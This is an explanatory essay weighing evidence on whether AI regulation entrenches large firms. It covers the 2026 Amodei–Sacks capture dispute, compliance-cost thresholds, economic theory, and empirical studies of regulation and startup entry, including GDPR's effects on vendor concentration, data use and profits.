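# Does AI Regulation Entrench Large Firms at Startups' Expense? The Evidence

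## The claim and the economics behind it

AI regulation is the set of laws that place duties on companies that build or use artificial intelligence. Some require the developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or let outsiders test their systems. Others govern a particular use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Complying costs money, and much of the cost is often the same for a small company as for a very large one. A common objection to regulating AI is therefore that the rules burden startups (young firms trying to enter or grow in a market) the most and so protect incumbents (firms that already have a large market share). Entrenchment means that a rule causes a lasting gain in the incumbents' position. It should be visible in market shares, in the entry and exit of firms, or in who gets funding.

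Economists have argued since the early 1970s about whom regulation serves. Opponents of AI rules often cite European data protection law, American bank regulation after 2008 and the licensing of new medicines as cases where small firms suffered most.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the leading developers to slow down under outside oversight. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, agreed within hours. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, replied on September 13 in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted. Sacks wrote that the two companies had a duopoly in frontier AI, so they could slow down whenever they liked. If they held out for their preferred rules, he argued, that would show their call to slow down was "just another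 bid for regulatory capture." Regulatory capture means that an industry steers the rules that should restrain it.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the building of its successors, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. Sacks called this capture too, and this time he gave an economic argument. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported his reply that these requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they do not work at all for the many small custom models now spreading through businesses.

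Startups had complained on their own behalf some months earlier, at a roundtable that Axios led in New York on June 3, 2026. According to Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech*, Creed co-founder Dmitri Mirakyan saw "a lot of trying to use regulation to create a wider barrier of entry." Josh Schwartz, who runs Phaselaw, thought it nearly impossible for a company to comply with every privacy law that covers it. Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI wanted startups to get new models before the public does. Only part of this bears on safety rules for the largest models, because Schwartz was talking about privacy laws and Jamei about access.

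The American Innovators Network, a lobbying coalition, sponsored the event. Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator launched the coalition with several AI companies. It has since added larger companies such as Scale AI, according to Business Wire (2026). The sponsorship doesn't make the founders wrong, but they weren't chosen as a representative sample of startups, so their remarks are better evidence of what the complaint is than of how many firms share it.

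Andreessen Horowitz has also published the fullest version of the argument. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, warn that high compliance costs on model development will divert startups' resources from their products and leave a more concentrated market with fewer choices for consumers. In the firm's later conversation *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller, who invests in such companies, describes a typical one as seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background, who have spent much of their investors' money on computing power. He says that if a law requires an impact report, Google or Meta can give the job to its lawyers, but the startup must hire someone to write it and then decide whether to accept the delay or stay out of the regulated market.

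In this version of the claim, regulation could reduce the number of challengers even if the labs sincerely want the rules and the rules make AI safer.

### The reply: thresholds spare the startups

Amodei answers that the proposals leave small firms alone. They use a size threshold, below which a duty does not apply. Lawmakers can set it by revenue, staff, spending or training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* (Kahn, 2026) reported Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to Quartz (2026), a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over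 $1 billion on AI research and development. A threshold like that would exempt the seven people around the table.

If a federal approval process covers only AI models above a certain size, a startup whose models are smaller needs no approval. One form of the capture charge seems to misread this kind of threshold. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) warned that under a process keyed to model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not.

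The better replies challenge the thresholds themselves. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, noted that startups dispute whether revenue carve-outs free them from heavier compliance burdens, and Appenzeller and Perault give reasons to distrust most kinds of threshold. Chips get faster, so a training-compute threshold that only a giant can reach today will one day be within reach of a hobbyist; Appenzeller calls any fixed number "a time bomb." According to figures from the same conversation, a widely used AI chip performs about four quadrillion operations a second, roughly a thousand times as many as its counterpart of ten years earlier. At that speed, a single chip would need almost 800 years to perform 10^26 operations, the number in the American frontier laws. After another thousandfold gain, it would need less than ten months. A startup rents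 many chips at once, so it would reach the threshold sooner than a hobbyist. The worry is sound in direction, but it supports revising the number every few years.

Thresholds based on training cost have a different weakness, since it is hard to say whose costs to include. If one developer spends $10 million refining a base model that cost another developer $40 million, the result could count as a $10 million model or a $50 million one. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run behind one small DeepSeek model cost under $1,000, but that including all the research behind it, at both DeepSeek and Meta, would bring the total closer to $1 billion.

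They therefore preferred a revenue threshold, since a company with large sales can pay for lawyers. But a16z found an exception here too, a company with few employees that reached $500 million in annualized revenue after about 15 months, which would put it in the same class as Google under California's frontier law. Perault adds that startups should be able to compete at the frontier, so even a compute threshold that kept perfect pace with technology would cover firms that a16z wants to exempt. By this point the two sides are no longer arguing about small firms. A company that trains frontier models on hundreds of millions of dollars of venture money is a startup in that it is young and trying to enter the market, but it is also the kind of developer that the safety laws are about.

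### Fixed costs, revenue and entry

A compliance cost is fixed if it does not grow with a firm's size or output, like the cost of having a lawyer read the statute or of writing a safety plan. It is variable if it grows with output, like the cost of checking each new customer's identity. The fixed burden on each dollar of revenue is the yearly fixed cost divided by yearly revenue. A rule with a fixed cost of $1 million a year takes 20% of revenue from a firm with $5 million in sales and 0.01% from a firm with $10 billion, a 2,000-fold difference. If both firms also pay a variable cost of half a cent per dollar of sales, the burdens become 20.5% and 0.51%, and the fixed cost still accounts for the entire gap.

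If every firm with revenue under $500 million is exempt, the small firm pays nothing and the giant still pays 0.01% of its revenue, so the giant now bears the larger relative burden. The arithmetic also gives little support to a16z's concern about fast-growing companies, since the same duty would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue. Such a company might still be hurt by a shortage of staff, because a few dozen engineers cannot produce audit papers the way a legal department can.

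Some critics conclude that the form of a rule matters. R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent* contrasts laws that mandate particular monitoring systems and compliance staff with laws that make firms pay for the harm they do. The Townhall columnist similarly contrasts audits, which cost every firm a similar sum, with liability, which scales with what the product does. Damages do scale this way, but defending a lawsuit also has large fixed costs, which are hard for a startup with no lawyers to bear.

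A high F/R does not by itself show that a rule affects the market. A firm enters only if its expected profit exceeds the cost of entry plus F, where F now means the total compliance cost over the founders' planning period. Suppose a product costs $10 million to build and compliance costs $3 million. A founder who expects to earn $12 million from the product would build it only if the rule didn't exist. One who expects $100 million would build it either way, and one who expects $8 million wouldn't build it even without the rule. The rule therefore stops only projects expected to earn between $10 million and $13 million, and F/R doesn't measure how many of those an industry has.

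Many AI startups have no revenue yet, which makes F/R infinite, so the venture capital a firm has raised is a better yardstick. Appenzeller mentions teams of a couple of PhD students that have raised more than $100 million. A cost of $1 million a year is less than 1% of what such a team has raised, but half the funds of a firm living on a first investment of $2 million.

### Why an incumbent might want a rule

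The classic theory behind the suspicion of regulation comes from George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. An industry could ask the state for cash, but new firms would enter to share it, so an industry with enough political power will try to use the state's coercive power to control entry instead. The rules will often slow the growth of new firms as well. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that federal control over deposit insurance had cut the entry of new banks by 60 percent. He also found that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, which complicates the claim that regulation serves large firms. Under the American oil import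 quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. An exemption for small AI developers would fit this pattern.

Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and a later essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version defended by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which rules that do good on balance for health or safety can still handicap small firms. Its examples are drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking law. The entrenchment claim requires only this milder version. Amodei's sincerity, or lack of it, is not evidence about market shares.

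An incumbent can gain from a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. When the fringe's costs rise, the small firms produce less, the price rises, and the dominant firm earns more on each sale. No rival has to go bankrupt, and the dominant firm need not lose money first, as it would in a price war. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose a rule adds $3 to the fringe's cost of making one more unit, and two thirds of that is passed on in the price. The dominant firm then gains as long as the rule adds less than $2 to its own cost per unit. The fraction passed on is (1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + d], where s is the dominant firm's market share, f is how strongly the fringe's output responds to price, and d is how strongly buyers respond. With s at one half, f at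 4 and d at 1, the fraction is two thirds. It is smaller if buyers can easily stop buying, or if the dominant firm already has nearly the whole market, because rivals then have little output left to cut.

The model fits the AI dispute imperfectly. It depends on the cost of producing one more unit, which a fixed cost doesn't change. A startup that has already paid for its audit has no reason to serve fewer customers. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, observe that the traditional literature dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost can help an incumbent only by driving rivals out or keeping them from entering, both of which Salop and Scheffman allow for. Any damage should therefore show up in entry, exit and the funding that makes entry possible.

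### Three propositions, and how to test them

The objection to AI regulation bundles together three propositions, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Compliance cost per dollar of revenue falls as firms get larger.
2. That difference changes entry, exit, funding or market shares.
3. The AI law in question puts the cost on startups.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Compliance may cost small firms far more per dollar of revenue than large ones, yet deter almost none of them if most projects are either very profitable or hopeless. A law may also impose heavy fixed costs that only the largest firms have to pay.

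Researchers can test the claim about cost with surveys and accounts of what firms of different sizes spend. Effects on the market are harder to establish. One of several methods is to study how firms respond to a jump in cost at a size threshold. Suppose a duty costing $1 million applies in full once revenue reaches $500 million, and a firm keeps ten cents of each extra dollar as profit. The firm must grow past $510 million before it earns more than it did just under the threshold, so a firm that would otherwise have ended up between the two figures does better to stop just short of $500 million. If many firms do this, there will be unusually many firms just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. Economists call the excess bunching, and read it as a sign that firms find the duty worth avoiding. However, firms can also produce bunching through creative accounting, without limiting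 their growth, and where only a handful of firms are near the threshold, the absence of bunching means very little.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the usual measure of market concentration, the extent to which sales gather in a few firms. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Very small firms barely affect the index. If one company has 60% of a market and forty startups have 1% each, the HHI is 3,640. If half the startups then close and the other half pick up their customers, it rises only to 3,680. A steady HHI is therefore poor evidence that startups are doing well, and a rising HHI does not show what caused the increase.

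Difference-in-differences estimates a rule's causal effect by comparing the change in a group the rule covers with the change over the same period in a similar group it does not cover. If the number of new firms falls from 100 to 80 a year under the rule and from 100 to 90 elsewhere, the method attributes ten of the lost firms to the rule and the other ten to whatever was happening everywhere. This works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. The estimate is also wrong if the rule pushes activity from one group into the other. If ten startups move across the border, one side loses ten and the other gains ten, so the estimate is a loss of twenty.

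Reading the statute and counting the companies above its thresholds mostly shows whether an AI law puts its costs on startups, but this can miss costs that covered companies pass on. In *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* (2025), the law firm Mintz told startup founders that California's frontier law was unlikely to apply to them directly but might still materially affect their business, including through commercial and reputational pressure. For instance, a large customer may write its own duties into a supplier's contract, and a startup that signs it will bear a cost even if the law doesn't apply to the startup directly.

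## Compliance costs by firm size across the economy

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), the broadest American study, found that the compliance burden is heaviest at firms with around 500 employees and lightest at the very smallest. It used government survey data on about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. If compliance costs were mostly fixed, firms would instead spend a smaller share of their budgets on them as they grew.

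### Measuring compliance from job tasks

Data on individual firms' compliance spending are scarce, so the three economists inferred it from the jobs people do. O*NET, a US government database, describes each occupation by its tasks, about 22 on average. The economists searched all 19,636 task descriptions for "regulation" and similar words, and for 34 less direct terms such as references to statutes or government agencies. After removing false matches by hand, such as a programmer's "codes", they kept 829 tasks and gave each a weight between 0 and 1. They then estimated the share of working time spent on regulation in each occupation by averaging the weights of its tasks, adjusted for each task's importance to the job. Compliance officers had the highest estimated share, at 34.3%.

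A firm's score is the share of its wage bill that pays for time spent on regulatory tasks. A firm scores 3.43% if it pays $100,000 to a compliance officer, 34.3% of whose time counts as regulatory work, and $900,000 to people whose jobs involve no regulatory tasks. The average firm scored 1.34% on the strictest definition and 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax compliance. Across the whole economy in 2014, wages for regulatory tasks totaled between $79 billion and $239 billion, or up to $289 billion with equipment.

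The index moves in the expected direction when the law changes. It rose among credit card issuers after Congress limited their fees in 2009. It fell in oil and gas extraction after a 2005 law exempted facilities from environmental rules, then rose again when the government tightened offshore regulation after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

### Why the burden peaks in the middle

On the strict definition, compliance takes about 1.1% of wages at firms with one or two employees and 1.67% at firms with around 500. Trebbi and colleagues find that mid-sized firms' share is on average 47% higher than that of the smallest firms and 18% higher than that of the largest. Trebbi and Zhang kept both figures in the version for *The Review of Financial Studies*. These figures imply that the share is about a quarter higher at the largest firms than at the smallest, the opposite of what fixed costs alone would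 produce.

The peak at mid-sized firms remains when the economists compare firms within one industry or follow the same firm as it changes size, though it is weaker in manufacturing and utilities. In 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized employers also ask for more regulatory skills than small or large ones do for the same occupation.

Exemptions and economies of scale seem to explain why relative compliance costs rise with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fall. Many rules exempt small firms, so duties accumulate as a firm grows. Inspectors might also overlook small firms. To check this, the economists separated the tasks that firms do more of when agencies add requirements from those they do more of when agencies hire enforcement staff. The tasks that respond to requirements account for 0.55 of the 0.57 percentage point difference between the smallest and mid-sized firms,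 so exemptions look like the better explanation for the rise. Above 500 employees, economies of scale outweigh the added duties. Specialists' share of compliance work almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000, and specialists do the work more cheaply than many employees who each do a little.

Compliance has fixed costs, but exemptions more than offset them for the smallest firms, at least in the costs that the index captures. The index omits several costs that matter for startups, including the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, the one most likely to stop a firm from entering. The data cover only existing firms, so they leave out founders who gave up because of the rules. The method also assigns every chief executive the same share of regulatory work, so a founder who spends a month on licences counts the same as the head of a conglomerate.

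The estimates also leave out spending on outside lawyers and accountants. In trade surveys cited by Trebbi and colleagues, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. These are industry averages, however, and a seven-person startup without a lawyer has to buy nearly all its legal advice.

The index measures compliance costs as a share of wages, but the entrenchment argument is also about costs per dollar of revenue. Suppose a small firm pays out 40% of its revenue in wages and a large firm pays out 10%. If compliance takes 1.1% of the small firm's wages and 1.4% of the large firm's, it takes 0.44% of the small firm's revenue and 0.14% of the large firm's, which reverses the ranking. Hopkins (1995), an older study that Trebbi and colleagues cite, measured paperwork and tax compliance costs against revenue and found the burden about twice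 as large at the smallest firms in its sample as at the largest.

### Do more rules mean fewer startups?

Even a heavy compliance burden on small firms would not show that fewer of them start. Trebbi and colleagues cite Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019) for the view that compliance costs that fall with scale suppress the entry of new firms and concentrate markets. That view has some circumstantial support, since new workplaces in the United States fell from 13.7% of all workplaces in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, while the body of federal rules kept growing.

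Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tested whether growing federal regulation caused the fall in startups. They compared 75 industries from 1999 to 2013 to see whether the startup rate fell more where regulation grew more. They measured regulation with RegData, a database from George Mason University's Mercatus Center that counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the Code of Federal Regulations and uses machine learning to estimate which industries each passage concerns.

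The two economists did not find that federal regulation explained the decline in dynamism, though both had expected it to play a large role. The result held when they allowed for delays of up to two years in regulation's effects, separated general rules from industry-specific ones, or included the regulation of suppliers and customers. Dynamism was falling in both lightly and heavily regulated industries.

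Bailey and Thomas (2015), in *Regulating Away Competition*, used an earlier version of the same database and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Across 215 more narrowly defined industries from 1998 to 2011, a 10% increase in regulation was associated with 0.5% fewer new firms and 0.9% less hiring. They found no increase in firm deaths and concluded that regulation keeps newcomers out without closing existing businesses.

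They also found that a 10% increase in regulation was associated with about 0.4% fewer births among firms with one to four employees and about 0.6% fewer among firms with 500 or more. Only the small-firm estimate was statistically significant, and they took this as evidence that regulation deters small entrants more than large ones. But the large-firm estimate is larger and much less precise, so the difference in significance doesn't support that conclusion. Their better evidence for entrenchment is that deaths among large firms fell by 0.9%, though this result is only weakly significant.

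### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's main estimate, with its margin of error, is consistent with a 10% increase in regulation changing the startup rate by between about −0.13 and +0.26 percentage points. In an industry with their average startup rate of 10.6%, Bailey and Thomas's 0.5% drop in births would be a drop of 0.05 points, well inside that range. That effect is also far too small to explain the long decline in the startup rate, which fell by about 15% between 1980 and the recession. At Bailey and Thomas's rate, regulation would have had to grow more than twentyfold to cause that decline. Both studies are consistent with federal rules slightly reducing entry and something else causing most of the decline.

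In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020) ran both models on the same data to find the source of the conflict. McLaughlin is one of RegData's creators. They found that the results conflicted because the models used different outcomes. Bailey and Thomas used the logarithm of the number of births, which measures proportional changes, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok used births as a percentage of existing workplaces. The version of the database, the breadth of the industry categories and the choice between firms and workplaces did not explain the conflict.

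The choice matters because a lasting fall in startups eventually reduces the total number of firms, which is the denominator of the startup rate. Take an industry with 1,000 firms, where 100 open and 100 close each year, and suppose a rule cuts openings to 90. The startup rate first drops to about 9%. But if a tenth of firms still close each year, the industry shrinks towards 900 firms and the rate returns to 10%, even though openings have permanently fallen by a tenth. Goldschlag and Tabarrok acknowledge that a rule can reduce the level of activity without changing the rate of entry. The number of entrants is therefore more useful for judging entrenchment.

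Chambers and colleagues call their negative result robust, but it isn't solid. The estimated effect of regulation on firm births was negative in four of their five datasets, and they name only two where it was also statistically significant. When they let the effect on the startup rate vary by industry and over time, they found that higher regulation was associated with the decline in that rate. A more flexible model can detect an effect that an average hides, but it also gives researchers more chances to find a spurious one.

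All of these studies depend on word counts, which can be wrong about even the direction of a change in regulation. Trebbi and colleagues found that RegData showed regulation of oil and gas extraction increasing after the 2005 exemptions. A clause saying that a duty "shall not apply" to small firms would also add to the count. Random errors in the count tend to push an estimate towards zero. Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested for this bias by comparing changes over longer periods and by merging industries into broader groups, and found little sign of it. Neither test helps if the count rises whenever lawmakers write exemptions.

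Goldschlag and Tabarrok count new workplaces as startups, including new branches of existing supermarket chains. They note that firm entry and workplace entry move closely together across the whole economy. But neither they nor Bailey and Thomas separate the venture-backed companies at the centre of the AI dispute from new restaurants and hair salons.

Causation may also run the other way. In a comment printed with Goldschlag and Tabarrok's article, Beata Javorcik suggested that regulators may target fast-growing sectors. Rules and startups would then increase together, and any harm from the rules would not show in the data. The data could also overstate the harm if incumbents lobby for rules in industries that newcomers are already avoiding. Bailey and Thomas raise the possibility of such lobbying, but their method removes only the differences between industries that stay constant over time.

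Goldschlag and Tabarrok tried to avoid this problem by looking at rules on an industry's suppliers, which are unlikely to be a response to startups in the industry itself. A 10% increase in those rules was associated with a startup rate about 0.7 points higher. Regulating suppliers is unlikely to cause so many startups. A third factor, such as new technology, more likely affected both, an objection Andreas Madestam raised in a second printed comment. The supplier test therefore weakens the case that regulation reduced startups, but it also casts doubt on the method behind the finding of no effect.

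### How an exemption can discourage growth

Exemptions for small firms also make it more expensive to grow. France is the best-known case, because many of its labour rules begin at 50 employees. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, report that many French firms have exactly 49 employees. They model the rules as a one-time cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a payroll tax in each later period above the threshold.

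Suppose the tax is 1% of wages, each worker earns €40,000, and each extra worker adds €4,000 to yearly profit before the tax. A firm with 49 workers then gains from growing only if it reaches at least 55, where it earns an extra €2,000 a year. If the one-time cost is €50,000, the firm would need 25 years at that size to recover it. A firm with enough customers to employ 70 people would recover it in less than a year. The threshold therefore holds back firms that expect their growth to be modest or temporary, but hardly affects those about to become large.

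By the same reasoning, a size threshold should discourage small innovations more than breakthroughs. An improvement that would justify hiring five more people is worth little to a firm with 49 employees, because the cost of the new duties would offset most of the gain, but an invention that would triple the firm's size is still worth pursuing.

The pattern extends beyond France. Trebbi and colleagues cite several studies of such rules, including *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, and say that Europe especially appears to have too many firms below the efficient size and too few in the middle. In *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses* (2024), Trebbi, Simkovic and Zhang draw a similar lesson from the hump in US compliance costs. Exemptions make it easier to enter a market but create "a big hill to climb" for firms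 that want to expand. A count of new firms would miss this kind of entrenchment, because the small firms survive while incumbents face fewer mid-sized rivals.

The average American increase is small, though. The rise from 1.1% to 1.67% of wages comes to about $250 a year per employee at the sample's average wage, or roughly $125,000 a year for a firm of 500 people. The true figure is higher because the index omits many costs, but an amount of that order seems unlikely to stop a healthy company from growing. An abrupt threshold that triggers a large duty could do so, and American bank law has several based on assets. The state frontier laws also have an abrupt threshold, at $500 million in revenue, but a company that reaches it is far larger than a French firm with 49 employees.

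### From the average to a single law

An average effect near zero can include large effects that cancel out. When Goldschlag and Tabarrok estimated a separate effect for each of the 50 titles of the Code of Federal Regulations, the estimates clustered around zero, but some titles were associated with more startups and others with fewer. Some rules plausibly help entrants. Hygiene inspections, for example, may make diners more willing to try an unknown restaurant. Other rules seem to hurt entrants. Trebbi and colleagues cite a study by List and co-authors (2003), which found that air quality rules sharply reduced the number of new plants in New York State in the 1980s.

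As a starting point, the averages suggest that an ordinary federal regulation will have a small effect on entry, and that the smallest firms won't necessarily bear the heaviest running costs. But an AI law may not be ordinary. A requirement to get approval before the first sale mostly imposes a set-up cost, which the compliance index leaves out. A law that exempts all but a few very large developers would barely change an average across a million workplaces, even if it had a large effect on those developers. Industry, state and year together explain little more than a third of the variation in the index, so firms differ widely even within one industry.

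Madestam advised studying one reform that affected some firms but not a comparable group, and proposed the Dodd-Frank Act. Europe's data protection law offers a similar opportunity because it took effect on a single day in 2018.

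## GDPR: market shares, venture funding and new products

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on May 25, 2018. It governs what organisations may do with personal data, including names, addresses and online identifiers such as IP addresses and cookies. A firm needs a legal basis for using such data, often the person's consent. It must keep the data secure, document how it uses them, report breaches promptly and respond when people ask to see, correct or delete their records. Many firms must also appoint a data protection officer. The law covers firms based in the EU and firms elsewhere that target people in the EU.

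Most of these duties apply to firms of any size. In slides on the law's effects, the economist Jiménez Hernández says that it affects over 20 million firms and has no minimum size. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The maximum is therefore €20 million for every firm with revenue under €500 million. For a firm with annual sales of €5 million, that is four years' revenue. In practice, regulators have been far more lenient with small firms. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, collected 1,730 published fines and found that a quarter were under €2,000.

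GDPR has no general exemption for small firms, so it is a good test of whether compliance costs burden them more than large firms and whether that changes the market. It provides little evidence about the effects of AI laws that exempt small developers.

### Market shares among website suppliers

Websites usually rely on outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts the vendors' servers, and researchers can record those contacts. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, did this for 27,303 popular sites. They took the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide. They opened each homepage up to 14 times between late May and early December 2018, through a connection that made the visitor appear to be in France.

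Just before the deadline, the average site used 14.5 vendors. A week later it used 12.4, about 15% fewer. The market also became more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues measured a vendor's market share as its share of all links between sites and vendors. By this measure, the HHI rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Sites cut advertising vendors most, by 24%, and the HHI for advertising rose 25%, from 348 to 436. All four HHI values are far below 2,500, the threshold for a highly concentrated market under the American merger guidelines of the time. But the change is more informative than the level, because sites often use several advertising vendors at once, which keeps the index low even when one vendor is on most sites.

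Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Both companies lost customers, but they gained share because other vendors lost proportionally more. The proportion of sites using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. These figures imply that links to Google's services fell by about 5%, while links to vendors other than Google and Facebook fell by almost a fifth. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

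Vendors lost business here because websites dropped them. The usual argument against regulation is different: a small firm leaves the market because it cannot afford the fixed cost of complying. Three quarters of the fall in vendor use happened within days of the deadline, too quickly for many vendors to have gone out of business. A site is liable for what it does with visitors' data, so each extra vendor is a legal risk. A site that wants fewer vendors may keep the ones with the best product or the most trusted compliance, so a small vendor could lose customers even if it could afford to comply.

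The fixed-cost explanation also fits poorly with what happened among vendors other than Google and Facebook, whose HHI fell by 6% in Johnson and colleagues' analysis. If compliance costs had been pushing out the smallest vendors, mid-sized vendors should have gained on them, raising the HHI. This evidence is only suggestive, because very small firms barely affect the index.

Economists had also predicted that consent would favour large companies, since people more readily agree to share data with companies they know. The study found little sign of this. Concentration rose by 25 points both at sites with a tool for requesting consent and at those without one. Few sites showed visitors a list of vendors.

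The difference matters for designing exemptions. Excusing small vendors from GDPR would have saved them money, but websites would still have been liable for the data they sent those vendors, and might even have trusted exempt vendors less. Mintz has warned startups about a similar problem, commercial pressure under California's frontier law.

### How much of the concentration lasted

By the end of 2018, the average site was using as many vendors as before the deadline, and the overall HHI was within 1% of its starting level. Advertising was the main exception among the large categories. Sites still used 6.3% fewer advertising vendors, and the HHI for advertising was also 6.3% higher. Hosting, audience measurement and social media were all slightly less concentrated than before GDPR.

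The recovery is hard to interpret because the study has no control group. American sites with European visitors must also obey GDPR, and some sites changed how they treated all visitors. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each site with itself, using a single scan from the two days before the deadline as the baseline. This method is more reliable for the sudden drop, since little else could have made thousands of sites remove vendors in the same week, than for a six-month change. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before GDPR. If it would have kept growing without the law, vendor use was still slightly lower than it would otherwise have been, even after returning to its old level.

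Weak enforcement may also explain the recovery. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a survey by the EU's central privacy body, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Websites may have cut vendors because they feared large fines, then added them back when none came. If so, the effect faded because the rule was not enforced, and stricter enforcement might have preserved the concentration. The effect lasted longest in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

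The size of the possible fine seems to have affected behaviour even without enforcement. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a mostly European audience. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks the same fine as one with many but has less to gain from their data.

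GDPR also created demand for new products. The share of sites using privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled by the end of the year, though from only about 2%.

The study measures how many sites each vendor served but contains no data on prices or profits, so it supports a narrow version of the entrenchment claim. The largest vendors gained market share immediately, and in advertising, the largest category, part of the gain lasted at least six months.

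### Costs at large and small firms

Surveys suggest that GDPR compliance has a large fixed component. According to figures that Demirer and colleagues cite, it costs small and medium-sized businesses about $1.7 million and the largest firms about $70 million. The large firms pay 41 times as much, but a small firm with a thousandth of their revenue would still pay about 24 times as much per dollar of revenue. However, survey averages vary widely, from $3 million to $13.2 million, depending on which firms took part, and the $1.7 million average is unlikely to apply to a startup of seven people.

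Demirer and colleagues used records from one of the largest cloud-computing providers. They followed about 37,000 firms that stored data only in Europe or only in the United States, and compared European firms with American ones in the same industry that had used similar amounts of storage or computing before GDPR. The two groups' usage had followed similar trends until GDPR took effect in May 2018. Two years later, the European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than the American firms' trend would have predicted.

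The law is partly meant to make firms store less data, so this fall isn't itself a measure of harm. To turn it into a cost, the economists estimated how firms combine data with computing power. They found that firms can't easily replace one with the other, so it takes a large increase in the price of one to make them change the mix even slightly. The change they observed was equivalent to a 22% rise in the cost of data, and 28% for software firms.

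The effect on total costs was far smaller, because data storage is a small part of what most firms spend. Variable production costs rose by about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. A software firm that spends €10 million a year on production would pay an extra €62,000. Across all the European industries in the study, the added costs totaled €18.1 billion a year.

The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which supports the claim that the burden is lighter for them. Salop and Scheffman's model requires this kind of difference, one that affects the cost of each extra unit. But where production costs rose by an average of 0.6%, the gap between large and small firms is probably similarly small, and an incumbent would gain little from it.

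The method leaves out fixed costs. A data protection officer's salary does not change whether it is worth storing one more gigabyte, so it has no effect on the choices the economists observed. They also restricted the sample to firms that had used the provider steadily for a year, starting two years before GDPR, which excludes every company founded after the law took effect. The results were similar for firms the provider classed as startups. But those startups had already entered the market, so the estimates don't measure how many founders the fixed costs deterred.

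### The effect on profits

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, looked at profits, which fixed costs do affect. They studied 276,638 patent-holding firms in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. They could not see who the firms' customers were, so they measured each firm's exposure to GDPR by the share of its industry's output in its country that went to EU consumers. They tested whether more exposed firms did worse after 2018. Their main sample left out European firms, because anything that hurt the European economy would have hurt those firms too.

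Profits at information and communication technology firms fell by 2.1% for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, while sales did not change. Across all industries in the study, neither profits nor sales changed significantly.

An earlier version of the research, which the two economists summarised for VoxEU, covered 61 countries and found that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% at firms targeting the EU. Many people cite the 8% figure, and commentators were still quoting it in 2026. The published version has a different sample and design, and its estimate of 2.1% applies only to technology firms.

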